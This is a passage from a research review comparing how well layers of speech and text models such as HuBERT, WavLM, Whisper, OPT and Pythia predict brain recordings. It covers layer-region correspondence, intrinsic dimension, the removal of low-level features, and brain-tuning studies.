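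In English speakers, the English HuBERT predicted brain responses to English sentences better than responses to Mandarin ones. The gap grew from .16 at the output of the model's convolutional layers, which process the sound first, to .31 at Transformer layer 10. In Mandarin speakers, the Mandarin HuBERT predicted responses to Mandarin sentences better, and the gap grew from .29 to .41. A simple model based only on sound frequencies predicted responses to both languages about equally well in each group, so the gaps are unlikely to come from acoustic differences between the recordings.

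In these comparisons the model and the listeners shared a language, so the gap could reflect the model's training, the listeners' experience, or both. Millet and colleagues changed only the training language, using the same listeners and stories. They found a reliable but tiny advantage for models trained on the listener's language, .002 in the average encoding score. The electrode study had only three Mandarin speakers.

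### Which models lead now

The models that best predict auditory cortex responses to everyday sounds are now Transformers trained to fill in masked sections of varied audio. In *Better audio representations are more brain-like*, Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2025) repeated Tuckute and colleagues' comparison on the same two datasets, using 36 models. Three newer families, EnCodecMAE, BEATs and Dasheng, outperformed the more specialised models from the earlier study. EnCodecMAE and BEATs did best, and the results were similar for both groups of listeners. The lead was clear with regression and smaller with RSA.

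EnCodecMAE comes in versions that differ only in their training data. The version trained only on clean speech predicted auditory cortex considerably worse than the version trained only on music, and the versions trained on varied sounds did best. The amount of data seems to matter less than the variety. Dasheng was trained on about 272,000 hours of audio and EnCodecMAE on about 11,000, yet Dasheng scored lower. Pepino and colleagues suggest that this is because nearly all of Dasheng's data came from videos in which the sound closely matches the picture, such as someone talking to the camera. Rain, distant voices and other background sounds may be rare in such videos.

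Models that did better on six tests of music, speech and environmental sounds also predicted the brain better, with a correlation above .8. Further training on labelled sounds made no significant difference to BEATs or Dasheng. In *Topographic Constraints Shape Brain-Like Component Structure in Auditory Models* (2025), networks with spatial constraints on their units predicted auditory cortex about as well as unconstrained ones.

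Large speech models best predict brain responses to continuous speech, and their scores are nearly equal. Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, tested the largest versions of Whisper, WavLM and HuBERT on the podcast ECoG recordings. Whisper and WavLM both scored .073 and HuBERT .069. These scores are low because they average over 1,268 electrodes, most of them outside the areas that respond to speech. The best electrodes in the superior temporal gyrus reached about .7.

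Whisper learned from transcripts, while HuBERT and WavLM learned from masked speech, so very different training objectives led to nearly the same score. Size does not explain the ranking, because HuBERT is the largest of the three (964 million parameters) and WavLM the smallest (317 million). The ranking excludes models fine-tuned on brain recordings, such as the WavLM models that Cheng and colleagues tuned to each listener.

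The two rankings differ because the stimuli determine which differences in brain activity a model has to predict. Among 165 mixed clips, many of these differences are between speech, music and other sounds, which a network trained only on clean speech was not trained to distinguish. A podcast is almost all speech, so a model has to predict how the brain's response changes from one moment of speech to the next, and detailed information about phonemes and words is more useful.

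Tuckute and colleagues' results support this explanation. Their best network explained between 61 and 88% of the variance in each of the six components across all the clips, but it explained 52% of the variance in the speech component within the speech clips and 54% in the music component within the music clips. So part of a high score on mixed sounds comes from telling the categories apart.

There is less evidence on music. In the study by Pepino and colleagues, the newest models best predicted both the music and the speech components. Models trained on a mixture of audio predicted the music components better than models trained only on music, and the speech components better than models trained only on speech. Older networks that start with a simulated inner ear still did well on components that mostly track sound frequency. The study used two-second clips, which contain little melody or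 rhythm, so these results may not hold for people listening to whole pieces of music.

These rankings also don't show how well BEATs would predict brain responses to a podcast, or how well Whisper would predict responses to barking dogs and running water, because the two sets of models were scored on different recordings.

### Early layers for primary auditory cortex, later layers beyond it

Tuckute and colleagues found that, in nearly all of the 15 networks that beat the filter bank, middle layers best predicted primary auditory cortex and deeper layers best predicted the regions behind, beside and in front of it. They found the best layer for each voxel and recorded its relative depth, from 0 for a network's first layer to 1 for its last. The deepest layers were almost never the best. The correspondence between regions and layers appeared in both groups of listeners and disappeared when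 the researchers shuffled the networks' weights, so it depends on training.

The correspondence between layers and regions is coarse. The three non-primary regions did not differ reliably from one another, and the exact position of the best layer varied with the network and the metric. Non-primary cortex was best matched by later layers under both regression and RSA, but the best layers under the two metrics were only weakly related (R² = .21). Noise is not the main reason, because the best layers under each metric were very similar in the two groups of listeners (R² = .87 for regression and .94 for RSA).

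The speech models show the same order over a larger part of the brain. Millet and colleagues found that the first Transformer layers of wav2vec 2.0 best predicted the primary and secondary auditory areas, while deeper layers best predicted the superior temporal sulcus and the inferior frontal gyrus. Vaidya and colleagues found that layer 9 of HuBERT's 12 Transformer layers (relative depth .75) had the highest average score. Lower layers did comparatively well in primary auditory cortex, while upper-middle layers did better in the angular gyrus and precuneus, two areas involved in processing meaning.

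Vaidya and colleagues then tested what each layer contained by using it to predict properties of the speech. Sound frequencies were easiest to recover from the lowest layers and word identity from the upper-middle ones. In wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, phonemes were easiest to recover from the uppermost layers, above the best layers for words. This reverses the expected order, since phonemes are smaller units than words. A possible reason is that the surrounding words help to identify an unclear phoneme.

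Li and colleagues extended the comparison down to the auditory nerve. They recorded from electrodes over Heschl's gyrus and the superior temporal gyrus while nine English-speaking patients listened to 599 sentences. They simulated the auditory nerve and the inferior colliculus, a midbrain relay, using established models of single cells. The first two rows of the table therefore show how well HuBERT matches other models, and only the last two use human recordings.

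| Site | Source of the responses | Best HuBERT Transformer layer (of 12) | Score relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory nerve | Simulation | 1 | 1.40 |
| Inferior colliculus | Simulation | 1 | 1.76 |
| Heschl's gyrus | Electrodes | 1 | 1.03 |
| Superior temporal gyrus | Electrodes | 10 | 1.23 |

Heschl's gyrus is an exception to this sequence. All the Transformer layers predicted it about equally well, and none did significantly better than the baseline, so layer 1 is hardly a peak there. This fits Millet and colleagues' finding that training adds little in the same region.

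The best layer also varied within the superior temporal gyrus. Layer 10 best predicted sites that stayed active throughout a sentence, although layers 6 to 12 were statistically tied. Layer 5 best predicted sites that responded mainly when a sentence began, but the only layer it significantly outperformed was the first Transformer layer.

Deeper layers may predict the superior temporal gyrus better because they draw on more of the preceding speech. Li and colleagues measured how much HuBERT's attention followed the boundaries of earlier phonemes and syllables. This rose with depth in the trained model but not in an untrained copy, and the layers where it was strongest also predicted the superior temporal gyrus best. They did not find the same relationship for Heschl's gyrus. The evidence is a correlation across 12 layers, and many other properties also change with depth.

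Shimizu and colleagues found something similar in Whisper. Its early layers keep precise detail about the last twentieth of a second of sound, while later layers cover about half a second in less detail. Primary auditory cortex combines sound over shorter periods than the areas around it, so it makes sense that it would match earlier layers.

Each voxel or surface electrode averages over a huge number of neurons, which could make the division between regions look sharper than it is. For *Deep Neural Networks Explain Spiking Activity in Auditory Cortex*, Ahmed, Downer and colleagues (2024) recorded from single neurons or small groups of them in three squirrel monkeys while the animals heard English sentences and monkey calls. The researchers tested six networks trained on speech. Scores typically peaked before the middle of each network, perhaps because the deepest layers specialise in letters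 and phonemes, which are meaningless to monkeys.

For both kinds of sound, the best-predicting layer tended to be deeper for non-primary neurons than for primary ones. But the two groups overlapped widely. Many non-primary neurons were best predicted by early layers, and the best layer for an individual neuron could be almost anywhere in the model.

Shimizu and colleagues averaged over all their electrodes and found that the best-predicting layers were late: layer 32 of 48 in HuBERT (relative depth .67), 20 of 24 in WavLM (.83), and 32 of 32 in Whisper's encoder (1.0). Cheng and colleagues also found the best layers of WavLM and Whisper in the upper half of the stack.

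## Text and speech models tested on the same listeners

When researchers test speech and text models on the same recordings, the best-predicting layer tends to be later in the speech models. In the fMRI data that Cheng and colleagues used, it was on average 56% of the way up the text models and 88% of the way up the speech models. But its position varies among the text models by more than this 32-point gap, and the figure for Whisper depends on whether its second half counts as part of the model.

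### Earlier results from the same three listeners

*Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, 2023) had already tested both kinds of model on these three people and their 20 hours of stories. The text models were six versions of OPT, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and two versions of LLaMA. The audio models were HuBERT, WavLM and Whisper. The researchers averaged each layer's scores over the whole cortex.

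The contrast mentioned earlier between OPT's late peak and LLaMA's early one comes from this study. In the 30-billion-parameter OPT, layer 33 of 48 scored highest (relative depth .69). LLaMA's scores declined slowly after their early peak. When the researchers needed a single layer from the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA, they used layer 18 of 60 (relative depth .30).

OPT-30B and LLaMA-33B are almost the same size, both take text, and both learned to predict the next word. So modality, training objective and model size cannot explain why their peaks are so far apart. LLaMA learned from far more text, 1.4 trillion tokens against OPT's 180 billion. Antonello and colleagues suggested that this explains LLaMA's slightly higher scores, but they left the difference in the best layer unexplained. López-Cardona and colleagues suggested that it explains both differences.

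The audio models did best in their upper-middle and top layers. Whisper's scores rose with depth, but WavLM's did not follow that pattern. Antonello and colleagues thought the difference was probably because they had used only Whisper's encoder, the stack that processes sound. WavLM's top layers have to prepare its output, but in Whisper a second stack, the decoder, does this, so the encoder may be less specialised near the top.

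Whisper's later layers predict best across the cortex as a whole, but regions differ. Antonello and colleagues fitted separate encoding models on LLaMA's layer 18 and on every second layer of Whisper, then combined their predictions using the weights that worked best for each voxel. Adding Whisper improved predictions almost only in auditory cortex and the mouth area of motor cortex. Within auditory cortex, Whisper's earlier layers had more weight in the primary area and its later layers had more weight outside it, as region-layer correspondence predicts.

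Antonello and colleagues also found an artefact that can distort a layer profile. Some voxels drift up or down during the first minute or so of a scan. A model that normally receives hundreds of words of context has only a few at the start of a story, so its activations mark the start of the scan, and the regression can use them to predict the drift. The artefact raised scores by up to 20%, mostly in and around early auditory cortex. It was strongest for speech models and for the early layers of text models. The team therefore left out the first 100 seconds of each test story. A study that includes them could overestimate how well the early layers of a text model predict brain responses.

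### The best layers of nine models

Cheng and colleagues tested six text models, three each from the OPT and Pythia families. They also tested three speech models, which were the base-plus and large versions of WavLM and the encoder of the largest Whisper. They scored all nine models on fMRI recordings from the same three listeners and on the podcast ECoG recordings from nine patients. The table lists the layer with the highest average score.

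| Model | Layers | Best layer, fMRI | Relative depth | Best layer, ECoG | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | 12 | 8 | .67 | 9 | .75 |
| OPT-1.3b | 24 | 17 | .71 | 15 | .63 |
| OPT-13b | 40 | 29 | .73 | 24 | .60 |
| Pythia-160m | 12 | 4 | .33 | 6 | .50 |
| Pythia-410m | 24 | 12 | .50 | 11 | .46 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 32 | 14 | .44 | 11 | .34 |
| WavLM base-plus | 12 | 10 | .83 | 7 | .58 |
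| WavLM large | 24 | 19 | .79 | 22 | .92 |
| Whisper large (encoder) | 32 | 32 | 1.00 | 31 | .97 |
| *Average, text* | | | *.56* | | *.55* |
| *Average, speech* | | | *.88* | | *.82* |

In the fMRI data, the best-predicting layer is later in every speech model than in every text model. All nine models predict the same voxels, so the choice of brain region cannot explain this difference.

The separation is narrow, though. Among the 12-layer models, WavLM base-plus peaks two layers later than OPT-125m, which peaks four layers later than Pythia-160m. Among the 24-layer models, WavLM large peaks two layers later than OPT-1.3b, which peaks five layers later than Pythia-410m. OPT's peaks are therefore closer to WavLM's than to Pythia's, although OPT and Pythia share a modality and a training objective.

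On ECoG, WavLM base-plus peaks at .58 of its depth, within the text models' range of .34 to .75, but WavLM large and Whisper still peak later than any text model. The peak for WavLM base-plus shifts by three layers, a quarter of its depth, between the two sets of recordings. The cause is unclear because the recording method, listeners and stories also differ.

Model size does not account for the gap between modalities. WavLM large has 317 million parameters and peaks at .79 on fMRI, while Pythia-410m, the text model closest to it in size, peaks at .50. Size may still matter within each text family. On ECoG, larger OPT and Pythia models peak earlier, which agrees with what Hong and colleagues found in the same podcast recordings. On fMRI, the peaks do not move earlier with size, and OPT's move slightly later.

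The training objective is harder to rule out, because all six text models learned to predict the next word and none of the speech models did. A late peak could come from the sound input, the different objectives, or both. The speech sample is also small, with only three models, two of which are versions of WavLM.

### How researchers count the layers

An error of one layer matters when the gaps are this small. A 12-layer Transformer has 13 sets of activations if the input to the first layer is counted, and programmers often number from 0. Cheng and colleagues list layer 10 of WavLM base-plus as its best for fMRI in their table, but refer to layer 9 as the best when they describe a later experiment. An earlier version of the table, which covers only two of the fMRI listeners, puts the ECoG peak one layer higher for eight of the nine models. The ECoG patients did not change between versions,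 so the most likely reason is a change in numbering.

One layer is .08 of the depth of a 12-layer model and .03 of the depth of a 40-layer one. In the worst case, the fMRI figures would be one layer too high for speech and one too low for text. Both versions of WavLM and all three versions of OPT would then peak at a depth of exactly .75. Pythia would still peak earlier and Whisper later, so the speech and text averages would remain well apart, but the claim that every speech model peaks later than every text model would be false.

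Cheng and colleagues also give Whisper's encoder 36 layers in one place and 32 in another. Antonello and colleagues count 32, which puts the fMRI peak at the last layer. If the encoder had 36, the same layer would have a relative depth of .89.

A larger uncertainty comes from what counts as the whole model. Whisper's encoder and decoder have equal numbers of layers. Hugging Face's *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, an online guide to the model, lists six of each for the base version and twelve of each for the small one. The largest Whisper has 32 of each, or 64 in all. The relative depth of its best fMRI layer is therefore

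32 / 32 = 1.0, counting the encoder alone

32 / 64 = 0.5, counting the encoder and decoder

Whisper's best layer and its score are the same in both lines. Including the decoder places that layer in the middle of the model, which lowers the average peak depth of the three speech models from .88 to .71, the same as OPT-1.3b.

Whisper's depth can reasonably be counted with or without its decoder. OPT and Pythia have one stack that runs from input to output, so the closest equivalent in Whisper is the full path from sound to transcript, including the decoder. But the decoder also receives the words it has already written, so scoring it would mix the two modalities. Cheng and colleagues did not score the decoder. One of its layers might have scored higher, so 0.5 is not a measured peak of the full model.

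A single best-predicting layer may not describe an encoder-decoder model such as Whisper well. López-Cardona and colleagues report on a study that compared Whisper's activations for different languages. The activations were most alike at the end of the encoder and in the middle-to-late layers of the decoder. This comparison used no brain data, but brain alignment might also peak in both places if the encoder and decoder each build an abstract description of the speech.

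### A study that favours Whisper's intermediate layers

The way layers are counted does not explain why a June 2026 study conflicts with Cheng and colleagues' result. Ciferri, Boccato and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding*, used the same nine patients and podcast, and counted only the encoder's layers. They found that Whisper's intermediate layers predicted the recordings best, with layer 4 the best of these. Cheng and colleagues found the ECoG peak in layer 31 of 32.

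Ciferri and colleagues used Whisper-base, whose encoder has six layers. They averaged the scores within each patient and tested whether layer 4's lead held across patients. It reliably beat layers 1, 2, 3 and 6 and what they call the final layer, but not layer 5. Counting layer 4, they name seven layers, one more than the encoder has. If the extra one is the input to the first layer, "layer 4" is the third Transformer layer, at a relative depth of .5. Otherwise its relative depth is .67.

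Model size is a plausible explanation, but probably not the whole one. Antonello and colleagues found that fMRI scores rose with depth in several models, including Whisper-base.

The two groups also gave Whisper different amounts of sound. Cheng and colleagues used 16-second windows, while Ciferri and colleagues used 2.2-second windows starting 0.2 seconds before each word. Late layers may add less when the model receives only a few words at a time, much as the deepest layers of text models need several words of context before they predict well.

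The studies also differ in how much of each layer's output they used. Cheng and colleagues took only the last vector of each window. In an early layer, that vector mostly describes the last instant of sound, while in a late layer it can summarise much more of the window. This choice should favour late layers. Ciferri and colleagues kept all 110 vectors for each word, so the vectors from an early or middle layer could together describe the whole course of the sound.

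They also replaced the usual linear regression with a recurrent network, which reads the 110 vectors in order and can combine them over time. The recurrent network may therefore perform some of the same computation as Whisper's later layers and reduce their advantage, as Liu and Kobayashi's recurrent network reduced the differences between layers in text models.

Ciferri and colleagues fitted linear regressions for comparison, but only on layer 4, where they predicted the recordings less well than the recurrent network. The missing experiment is to score all six layers with linear regression, once with every vector and once with only the last. Until someone does this, we cannot tell from the two results whether Whisper's best layer depends on its size, the length of the sound or the method of prediction.

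In Ciferri and colleagues' data, the best layer also depended on the time relative to the start of a word. Early layers did best before and around the start, and middle layers did best afterwards. Choosing a single best layer for the whole four-second response averages over these periods.

### Intrinsic dimension and the layer profile

Cheng and colleagues asked why an intermediate layer usually predicts brain activity better than the last one. They propose that models first build a rich description of what the input means, then narrow it down to what the output requires. If so, the layers with the richest description should match the brain best.

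Cheng and colleagues measure richness by *intrinsic dimension*, an estimate of how many independent directions a layer's activations vary in, allowing for curved shapes. Points along a coiled wire spread out in three directions, but one number, the distance along the wire, locates each point, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. The effective dimensionality that Tuckute and colleagues used counts only straight directions and would give the wire a higher value. Cheng and colleagues also tried linear measures, which tracked the brain scores less well.

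The estimate comes from distances between neighbouring points. If points fill a d-dimensional space evenly, the number within a distance r of any one of them grows in proportion to rᵈ. Let r(k) be the distance to a point's k-th nearest neighbour. Reaching twice as many neighbours requires going farther by a factor of about

r(2k) / r(k) ≈ 2^(1/d)

On a flat sheet, where d = 2, the ratio is about 1.41. In ten dimensions it is about 1.07, because a small step outward takes in many more points. The estimator computes the value of d that makes the ratios for all the points most probable. The estimate depends on k, so Cheng and colleagues chose values of k that gave stable estimates. Halving or doubling k moved the peak by at most four layers, in models where the curve was nearly flat.

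They measured intrinsic dimension on 10,000 passages of 20 words from a general collection of text for the text models, and on 10,000 audiobook clips for the speech models, rather than on the podcast stories. It therefore describes what a layer does with ordinary input, independently of any brain recording.

In most of the models, it rises to a peak and then falls. For fMRI data, the peak was within two layers of the best-predicting layer in every model except OPT-13b, where it was four layers away. For ECoG data, it was within two layers in all nine models. Properties of meaning and grammar were also easiest to recover near the peak, while surface properties became harder to recover with depth.

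Dimension peaks later in the speech models, at an average relative depth of .84 compared with .54 in the text models. These averages are close to those for brain prediction but use no brain data, so the gap between modalities is less likely to come from the choice of voxels or the noise in the scans. The later peak fits the idea that speech models need extra layers to extract words from sound. However, the ranges for the two modalities meet here as well, with OPT-125m and WavLM base-plus both peaking at layer 9 of 12.

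### Intrinsic dimension compared with next-word prediction

To test the rival explanation, next-word prediction, Cheng and colleagues trained a linear map from each layer to the model's vocabulary. They then measured the *surprisal* of the actual next word, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to it and is lower when the prediction is better. For speech models, they cut off clips before a word and trained a map from the activations to Whisper's vocabulary.

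In all six text models, surprisal fell steadily through to the last layer, but that layer was never the best at predicting brain activity.

The table gives the rank correlation across layers between each measure and the whole layer profile. Values in the surprisal columns would be close to −1 if next-word prediction explained the profile, and values in the dimension columns would be close to 1 if intrinsic dimension did.

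| Model | Surprisal, fMRI | Dimension, fMRI | Surprisal, ECoG | Dimension, ECoG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | −.62 | .90 | −.15 | .97 |
| OPT-1.3b | −.82 | .82 | −.41 | .97 |
| OPT-13b | −.83 | .85 | −.53 | .82 |
| Pythia-160m | .33 | .33 | −.61 | .83 |
| Pythia-410m | −.39 | .91 | −.60 | .88 |
| Pythia-6.9b | −.27 | .94 | .33 | .88 |
| WavLM base-plus | .85 | −.14 | −.09 | .21 |
| WavLM large | .83 | .90 | .60 | .42 |
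| Whisper large (encoder) | −.98 | .97 | −.64 | .64 |

Intrinsic dimension predicts the scores better than surprisal overall. When one statistical model of the fMRI scores included both measures, a rise of one standard deviation in dimension was associated with a rise of .63 standard deviations in the score, and surprisal added nothing. For ECoG, both measures contributed, but dimension's effect was about four times as large as surprisal's.

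The evidence is uneven across models. For the two larger OPT models on fMRI, and for Whisper on both kinds of recording, the measures do about equally well. In Whisper's encoder, next-word prediction accuracy, dimensionality and brain prediction accuracy all increase with depth, so Whisper cannot help distinguish between the explanations. Neighbouring layers also have similar activations, so 12 layers provide far fewer than 12 independent observations.

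Dimension correlates less strongly with the fMRI score in the speech models than in the text models. When Cheng and colleagues pooled the layers of all the models in each group, the correlation was .88 for text and .40 for speech.

The clearest exception is WavLM base-plus. Its dimension peaks close to its best-predicting layer, but across all its layers, dimension is not reliably related to how well a layer predicts brain responses, and in one of the three listeners the correlation is negative (−.52). Cheng and colleagues attribute this to auditory cortex, which this model predicts mainly from low-level features of the sound.

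The link between intrinsic dimension and prediction score does not hold near primary auditory cortex, even for text models. OPT-1.3b predicts many voxels there reasonably well, with scores above .2, but its high-dimensional middle layers have no particular advantage in predicting them. Across all voxels with scores above .2 in one listener, the average correlation between dimension and score was .73, and it was strongest in frontal and temporal language areas. Intrinsic dimension is therefore a candidate explanation for which layer best predicts language areas, but not for every part of the brain that responds to speech.

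### Does higher dimension cause better predictions?

Cheng and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9b through its training to check whether dimension and brain scores correlate across layers only because both are high in the middle of a Transformer. The two rose together during training, with a correlation of .96 on fMRI and .64 on ECoG. The peak in dimension moved between layers and ended up near the best-predicting ones. The match therefore depends on what the model has learned, not just on its architecture. But training improves many abilities at once, so this result cannot show which of them matters.

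They then fine-tuned WavLM base-plus to predict each listener's fMRI responses from the model's layer 9. This raised its encoding score, as intended, and also its intrinsic dimension and semantic content. They measured semantic content by how well the activations predicted a vector for the meaning of the current word. Other brain-tuning studies have found similar gains in semantic content.

Cheng and colleagues describe this as a causal link. The experiment shows that training a model to match the brain can raise its dimension, but not that raising a layer's dimension improves its match to the brain.

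Two control experiments count against the reverse claim. In one, the researchers fine-tuned the same layer of WavLM to reproduce the activations of Llama-3-8B, a text model, for the same stories. The encoding score and semantic content rose again, but intrinsic dimension did not. A model can therefore become better at predicting the brain without an increase in its intrinsic dimension. The rise in semantic content alone also conflicts with the researchers' suggestion that richer meaning entails higher dimension.

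The other control used high-dimensional features that contain no knowledge of language. Cheng and colleagues gave each word a random vector and passed it through random projections and sine functions, with 128 to 2,048 outputs. As the intrinsic dimension of these features grew, their average fMRI score rose slightly and levelled off at about .04. The best layers of the trained models scored above .1, even though their dimension was lower. Higher dimension alone is therefore not enough for good predictions, although it can still affect a regression statistically.

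The results favour semantic content as the more direct cause, because it rose in both fine-tuning experiments, whereas dimension rose in only one. The evidence is incomplete, since both experiments used a single layer of one speech model, and fine-tuning may have changed other properties that nobody measured. That model, WavLM base-plus, also fitted the original account least well, so larger speech models might respond differently.

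*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that image models with lower, rather than higher, intrinsic dimension better predicted fMRI responses to photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset. This included responses in an area of higher visual cortex that responds to bodies. The relation was strongest when the researchers estimated dimension from small neighbourhoods of similar images.

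Yu and colleagues compared different models with one another, while Cheng and colleagues compared layers within a model, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Intrinsic dimension could peak in the best layer of every network and still be lower in the better networks. But Yu and colleagues' result means that high intrinsic dimension is not a general sign of similarity to the brain, and that the result for text and speech cannot be assumed to hold for image models until their layers are tested.

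## Text and speech models after low-level features are removed

A text model and a speech model can predict the same brain region for different reasons. In the main experiment on this question, researchers removed simple information about sounds and spelling from the models' activations. Two speech models then lost nearly all their ability to predict language regions, while three text models kept most of theirs. Later work suggests that larger speech models capture some meaning. Fine-tuning a speech model on brain recordings increases its semantic content and moves the layer that best predicts language regions towards the top. Training can therefore change the best layer even when the modality stays the same.

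### How the removal works

Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, used fMRI recordings of six people who each read and listened to the same 11 stories. In the reading sessions, words appeared one at a time, each for its duration in the spoken version. The text models were BERT, the small version of GPT-2, and FLAN-T5, which has both an encoder and a decoder. The speech models were wav2vec 2.0 and a small version of Whisper.

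The researchers described the part of the story covered by each scan using low-level features. The textual features included the number of letters and words. The speech features included sound frequencies, diphones (pairs of neighbouring phonemes) and 108 phonological features, which describe properties such as how vowel-like the speech is. For reading, they also measured the motion of the words on the screen.

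Features were removed one at a time, each in three steps. W is a table of a layer's activations, with one row per scan, and L is the matching table for the feature.

1. Fit a ridge regression that predicts W from L. This gives weights θ.
2. Subtract the prediction, which leaves the residual R = W − Lθ.
3. Fit a new encoding model on R and compare its score with the original one.

For example, if one activation value rises by 0.5 for every extra word in a scan, the second step subtracts half the word count from it. A large drop in the score means that the original match depended heavily on information that the feature also contains.

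Oota and colleagues divided each encoding score by a noise ceiling, which they estimated from how well the other participants' brain activity predicted the same voxel. They then averaged the results over layers. Their "late language regions" are the angular gyrus, the lateral temporal cortex, and the inferior and middle frontal gyri.

### Which matches survive

Before any low-level features were removed, all three text models predicted activity across the brain better than both speech models, even while people listened. Text models also predicted early auditory cortex, although they had never received any sound, and speech models predicted early visual cortex while people read. This can happen because words with more letters usually have more phonemes, so a text model that tracks word length also tracks something about the sound.

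The table gives the approximate drops that Oota and colleagues report for individual features.

| Region and task | Feature removed | Drop, text models | Drop, speech models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early auditory, listening | Number of letters | Over 30% | Over 30% |
| Early auditory, listening | Phonological features | 30% | Over 50% |
| Early visual, reading | Number of words | Over 20% | Over 20% |
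| Early visual, reading | Phonological features | 20% | Over 35% |
| Late language, both tasks | Phonological features | 10% | Over 80% |

Text and speech models differ most in the late language regions. Oota and colleagues conclude that speech models "lack brain-relevant semantics" and that their match to these regions comes entirely from low-level features. "Almost entirely" would be safer because, although the main text describes a fall to chance, the appendix puts performance at about 10–15% after letter and word counts are removed.

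After low-level features were removed, speech models still predicted activity in early auditory cortex well, so they capture something about sound that none of the listed features describes. The text models' match there was almost entirely due to textual features. The paper is inconsistent about speech models and early visual cortex. Its conclusions attribute the whole match to low-level features, but its results describe a considerable match that remains after those features are removed.

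Less is known about individual layers. For wav2vec 2.0 during listening, removing phonological features lowered the scores across the layers, in primary auditory cortex and in late language regions. Low-level speech features were also easier to recover from the model's higher layers than from its early ones. Vaidya and colleagues had found the same for phonemes, though not for sound frequencies. A late layer of a speech model could therefore predict the brain best because it has the clearest information about phonemes, so a late best layer is not in itself evidence that the model matches the brain through meaning.

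### What linear removal misses, and what else it takes

The method removes only what a feature predicts linearly. If part of the activations tracks the square of the word count, or whether a word is unusually long, some of that information stays in the residual, and the encoding model, though also linear, can still use it. The formula also subtracts only the feature's value for the same scan, while the encoding model uses activations at six delays, so traces of the feature from neighbouring scans could survive. For both reasons, the text models' remaining score in language regions may not be purely about meaning.

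The opposite problem is more serious for the claim about speech models. Sound and meaning are correlated, so removing one takes away part of the other. Suppose that a region responds only to meaning, and that a model's activation is a noisy copy of the same meaning. If ρ is the correlation between the meaning and a sound feature, removing the feature multiplies the encoding score by a factor between

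1 − ρ² and √(1 − ρ²)

With a correlation of .7, the score falls by 49% when the model's activation is very noisy and by 29% when it has no noise, although neither the region nor the model responds to sound. The same removal therefore lowers the score more for a model that captures meaning weakly than for one that captures it well.

Removing diphones lowered BERT's score in late language regions by 20 to 40% in the participant whose brain map Oota and colleagues show. BERT learned only from text, so the removal must have taken away information about words. The researchers suggest this happened because many short, common words consist of a single diphone.

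Even so, the overlap between sound and meaning probably cannot explain the whole result. In the simplified case above, a drop of 80% would require a correlation of about .9 or more. Removing the same phonological features lowered the text models' alignment with the same regions by only about 10%, so most of the meaning that text models share with these regions does not overlap with phonological features. The overlap could be greater in speech models if the little meaning they capture concerns words that are easy to identify from a few sounds.

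Besides modality, the text and speech models differ in their training data and objectives, as Oota and colleagues acknowledge. The text models received up to 20 words of context, while the speech models received about two seconds of sound, but lengthening the sound window to 16, 32 or 64 seconds gave the same pattern.

Model size seems to matter more. Shimizu and colleagues also applied variance partitioning to their large speech models, which separates what two sets of features explain jointly from what each explains alone. To describe meaning, they had GPT-4 answer 56 yes-or-no questions about each word, such as whether it involved a physical action. In part of the inferior frontal gyrus, these answers explained some brain activity that sound, phonemes and grammar did not. The speech models accounted for about 40% of this additional activity.

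That share increased with model size and layer depth. Shimizu and colleagues therefore think Oota and colleagues underestimated speech models by using a small Whisper model. The two results are compatible if small speech models capture very little meaning and large ones capture some. Shimizu and colleagues cannot rule out that an unmeasured low-level feature explains part of their 40%.

Two other studies suggest that Whisper contains useful information about words. *Deep-learning models reveal how context and listener attention shape electrophysiological correlates* compared Whisper with GPT-2 using EEG, and Shimizu and colleagues cite it as evidence that speech models represent words in a way that helps predict brain activity. *A unified acoustic to speech to language embedding space* used 100 hours of ECoG recordings from real-life conversations. Whisper's acoustic, speech and word-level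 activations all predicted brain activity, and the order of these levels in the model matched their order in the cortex.

### Information that wav2vec 2.0 and GPT-2 share

*Do self-supervised speech and language models extract similar representations as human brain?* found that, in auditory cortex, the information speech models share with text models is not mostly low-level. This suggests that speech models match the brain through more than low-level features. The researchers recorded from electrodes on the brains of 16 English-speaking patients who listened to 599 separate sentences, and analysed the 822 electrodes that responded to speech. They compared wav2vec 2.0 with GPT-2 XL, using each model's best layer for each electrode.

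GPT-2 and wav2vec 2.0 both predicted brain activity better than sound frequencies did, and wav2vec 2.0 consistently did better than GPT-2. In auditory cortex and the neighbouring middle temporal gyrus, the two models' predictions shared nearly 50% of their variance.

The researchers used canonical correlation analysis to find what the models had in common. This method finds a weighted sum of wav2vec 2.0's activations and a weighted sum of GPT-2's activations that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The researchers treated the first 50 pairs as shared information and the rest as specific to each model. The shared information accounted for most of what the models could predict. The information specific to wav2vec 2.0 still predicted some brain activity, but the information specific to GPT-2 added little.

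They then divided the shared part into three kinds of information. They used sound frequencies for acoustics and fixed word vectors for the meanings of individual words. For context, they took a middle layer of GPT-2 and subtracted whatever its first layer could predict, the same kind of removal Oota and colleagues used. The contextual part predicted brain activity about as well as the whole shared part, and better than either of the others.

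This is evidence that a model trained only on sound learns something about context that GPT-2 also learns and that helps predict brain activity. It is weaker evidence about meaning, because "context" here is whatever GPT-2's middle layer adds to its first, which could include how far into the sentence a word comes. Li and colleagues found that many sites in the superior temporal gyrus respond mainly when a sentence begins, so position alone could produce some of the match. Shimizu and colleagues cite a study in which simple properties such as word rate and position accounted for most of the brain activity that GPT-2 XL explained.

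The results also concern different brain regions. Most of the shared information was in and around auditory cortex, while Oota and colleagues' strongest claim is about regions further from it. wav2vec 2.0 could share contextual information with GPT-2 in the superior temporal gyrus and still predict activity in the angular gyrus mainly through phonemes.

### Fine-tuning speech models on brain recordings

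If speech models lack the information that language regions respond to, brain recordings might supply it. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper's encoder to predict fMRI responses. Each model had 12 Transformer layers and about 90 million parameters. The recordings came from eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories.

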